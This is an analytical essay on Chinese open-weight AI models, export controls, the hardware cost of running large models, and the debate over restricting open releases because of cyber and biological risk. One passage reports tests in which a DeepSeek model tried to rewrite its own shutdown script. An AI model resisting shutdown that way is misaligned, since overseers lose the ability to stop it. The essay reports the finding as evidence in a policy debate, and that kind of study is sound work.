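Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's rules matter most to whether new models are released openly. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported policy analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change as models such as GLM-5.2 closed the gap. Xi Jinping then told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness", which some observers thought settled the question. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) disagreed,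 concluding that Beijing had not decided how to balance development and security. Xi's speech also called for security and control, and Chinese law gives equal emphasis to development and security.

In October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Until the final list is ready, companies must register specified exports in advance.

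The proposal treats downloads more strictly than online services. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that the controls would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad, but not foreign access through apps, websites and APIs. The same account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

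Open releases have continued since, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Zero Energy forecast gives an 80% chance of release. That is too high if officials treat a general-purpose model that can write exploits as a technology for generating malicious code, but it may be too low if registration turns out to be a formality.

DeepSeek has since published its own policy, dated 3 December, under which approval to offer a model online no longer implies approval to publish its weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate with the strongest model people can already download and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes restrictions on opening the weights of its most capable models. If DeepSeek uses the comparison to judge added risk, whichever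 developer reaches a capability level first will face the hardest decision, and later releases at that level will be easier to approve.

Other governments have less influence over these releases. A rule in Washington or London against publishing dangerous weights would bind local developers but not Chinese ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. A control on chips affects models that developers have yet to train, so one that took effect in early 2027 would probably come too late to delay a capability forecast to arrive that spring.

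### From downloadable to usable

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used for each. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each, the precision at which CAISI ran its predecessor. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. GLM-5.3 fits on one such server, with about a third of the memory left for the text it is processing. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and would need at least 12 H200s, which in practice means two servers.

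Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but renting is much cheaper. At an illustrative $4 an hour for each processor, GLM-5.3 would cost $32 an hour, or about $1,500 for two days, and Kimi K3 would cost $64 an hour, or about $3,100 for two days. Each of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 took up to two days and cost about $1,000. Paying a hosting company by the token can cost even less, because one server handles many customers at once. AISI's runs on a cyber range with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 each at advertised prices.

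A state or a technology company can therefore use an open-weight model within days of its release, and so can a small criminal group that can rent a server. An attacker who can't afford to rent a server, or doesn't want a provider involved, has to wait for a smaller model.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. According to Longterm Wiki, the lag was 6 to 12 months for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI's list of work on open-weight models, which runs to late October 2026, has no newer estimate.

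The models in that study had at most 40 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 70 times as many, and its weights alone would fill 49 of those cards. (A workstation with enough ordinary memory can run a very large model too, but slowly.)

Epoch AI measured that lag of 6 to 12 months from the best models of any kind. The best open-weight models of any size trailed by four months on average in early 2026, so someone with a gaming card waits roughly two to eight months longer than someone who can rent a server. The next table adds those two to eight months to the release date of GLM-5.3 and to mid-March 2027, the median date for Zero Energy if the usual lag holds and somebody releases the weights.

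| Attacker | Hardware | Building complete exploits | Solving Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or large company | Its own servers | By 6 September 2026 | Mid-March 2027 |
| Small group with some money | Rented servers | By 6 September 2026 | Mid-March 2027 |
| Individual | One gaming card | November 2026 to May 2027 | Mid-May to mid-November 2027 |

The date in the last row is probably too early. Epoch AI used general benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond, none of which tests hacking, and warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Small models may also perform poorly on attacks that take dozens of steps.

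Falling prices shorten the wait for people who rent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software tests. If the price falls by a factor *k* each year, an attacker with a budget *B* can afford something that now costs *C* after

ln(*C*/*B*)/ln *k* years

If the cost of hacking falls as fast as the cost of those other tasks, an attack that cost $1,000 in October 2026 will cost $100 between October 2027 and March 2028, 12 to 17 months later. Such delays mostly protect people from amateurs, because someone who already has $1,000 doesn't have to wait, and neither does an attacker who runs a model on hijacked machines, a possibility Japan's AI Safety Institute has mentioned.

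### The dispute over limiting open release

Some people think a short lag means governments or developers should restrict open releases. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argued in April that if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster" (quoted by Lambert). An organisation that takes a year to replace a system can't do it in the four to seven months that AISI measured, and no one can recall released weights if defenders need more time. GLM-5.3's six successful attacks on Firefox are strong evidence for this side because Firefox is a real product and anyone can download the model.

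Open release also removes protections against a model's own misbehaviour. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that, in tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

Opponents of limits reply that open weights help defenders too. A company can use them to search its own code for flaws without sending the code to an outside provider or risking a refusal. The Firefox experiment also supports this side, because it led Mozilla to fix an unpublished flaw. But the partners in Project Glasswing found thousands of flaws with a closed model, so large-scale defence doesn't require publishing weights. Open weights matter most to defenders whom closed developers leave out, so this argument would be considerably weaker if small companies and foreign institutions had wider access to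 closed models.

Another objection is that attackers already have alternatives. Some can get past a closed model's safeguards, and everyone can keep using GLM-5.3, so blocking another model of the same strength would achieve little. This is persuasive for models no stronger than the best one already available to download, but not for the first stronger model, which has no downloadable substitute. If developers repeatedly use this argument to justify small improvements, the total increase can also become large. Five releases that each beat the previous best by two ECI points may each look harmless next to the one before, but together they add ten points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

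The opponents have a stronger argument when they point out that capability scores don't measure harm. Lambert notes that an exploit is only one step in a crime, and nobody has tied October's incidents to GLM-5.3. But evidence of harm appears only after a model is released, and the release can't be undone. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 came out are also hard to interpret because defenders had a head start.

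How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders fix exposed systems. If they halve the number of exposed systems every six months, 56% are still exposed after five months and 40% after eight, so three more months are valuable. If halving takes two years, 87% are still exposed after five months and 79% after eight, so the same delay achieves far less. Nobody has measured this rate well, so it is hard to settle the argument about cyber with a better estimate of the lag.

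A few months' delay may give less protection in biology than in cybersecurity. Google bases its security recommendations partly on how well society can respond. It expects automated defences and adaptation to reduce the damage from a leaked hacking model, but considers defences against some biological and chemical threats hard to build. If that is right, a limit on weights that help people make biological weapons would have to last much longer than a few months to be worth having. The evidence on how long closed models stay ahead is also weakest in biology.
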